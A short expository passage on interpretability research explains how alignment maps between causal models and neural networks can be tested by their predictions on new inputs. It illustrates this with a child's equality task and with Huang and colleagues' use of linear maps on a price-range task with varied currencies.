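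Geiger and colleagues propose testing interpretations by their predictions on new inputs, and the same test applies to alignment maps. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If the child compares the two objects in each pair and then compares the results, the child should also be able to solve the task with arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. A map fitted only to shapes and faces might control every answer in the original test but fail to predict any answers for arrows.

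Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models. In one task, the model had to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and the researchers could vary the currency, for example from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Causal variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether the model would answer correctly on such variations. This supports linear maps as a practical tool, but the researchers used only linear maps, so the study can't show whether a non-linear map would have predicted the answers better.
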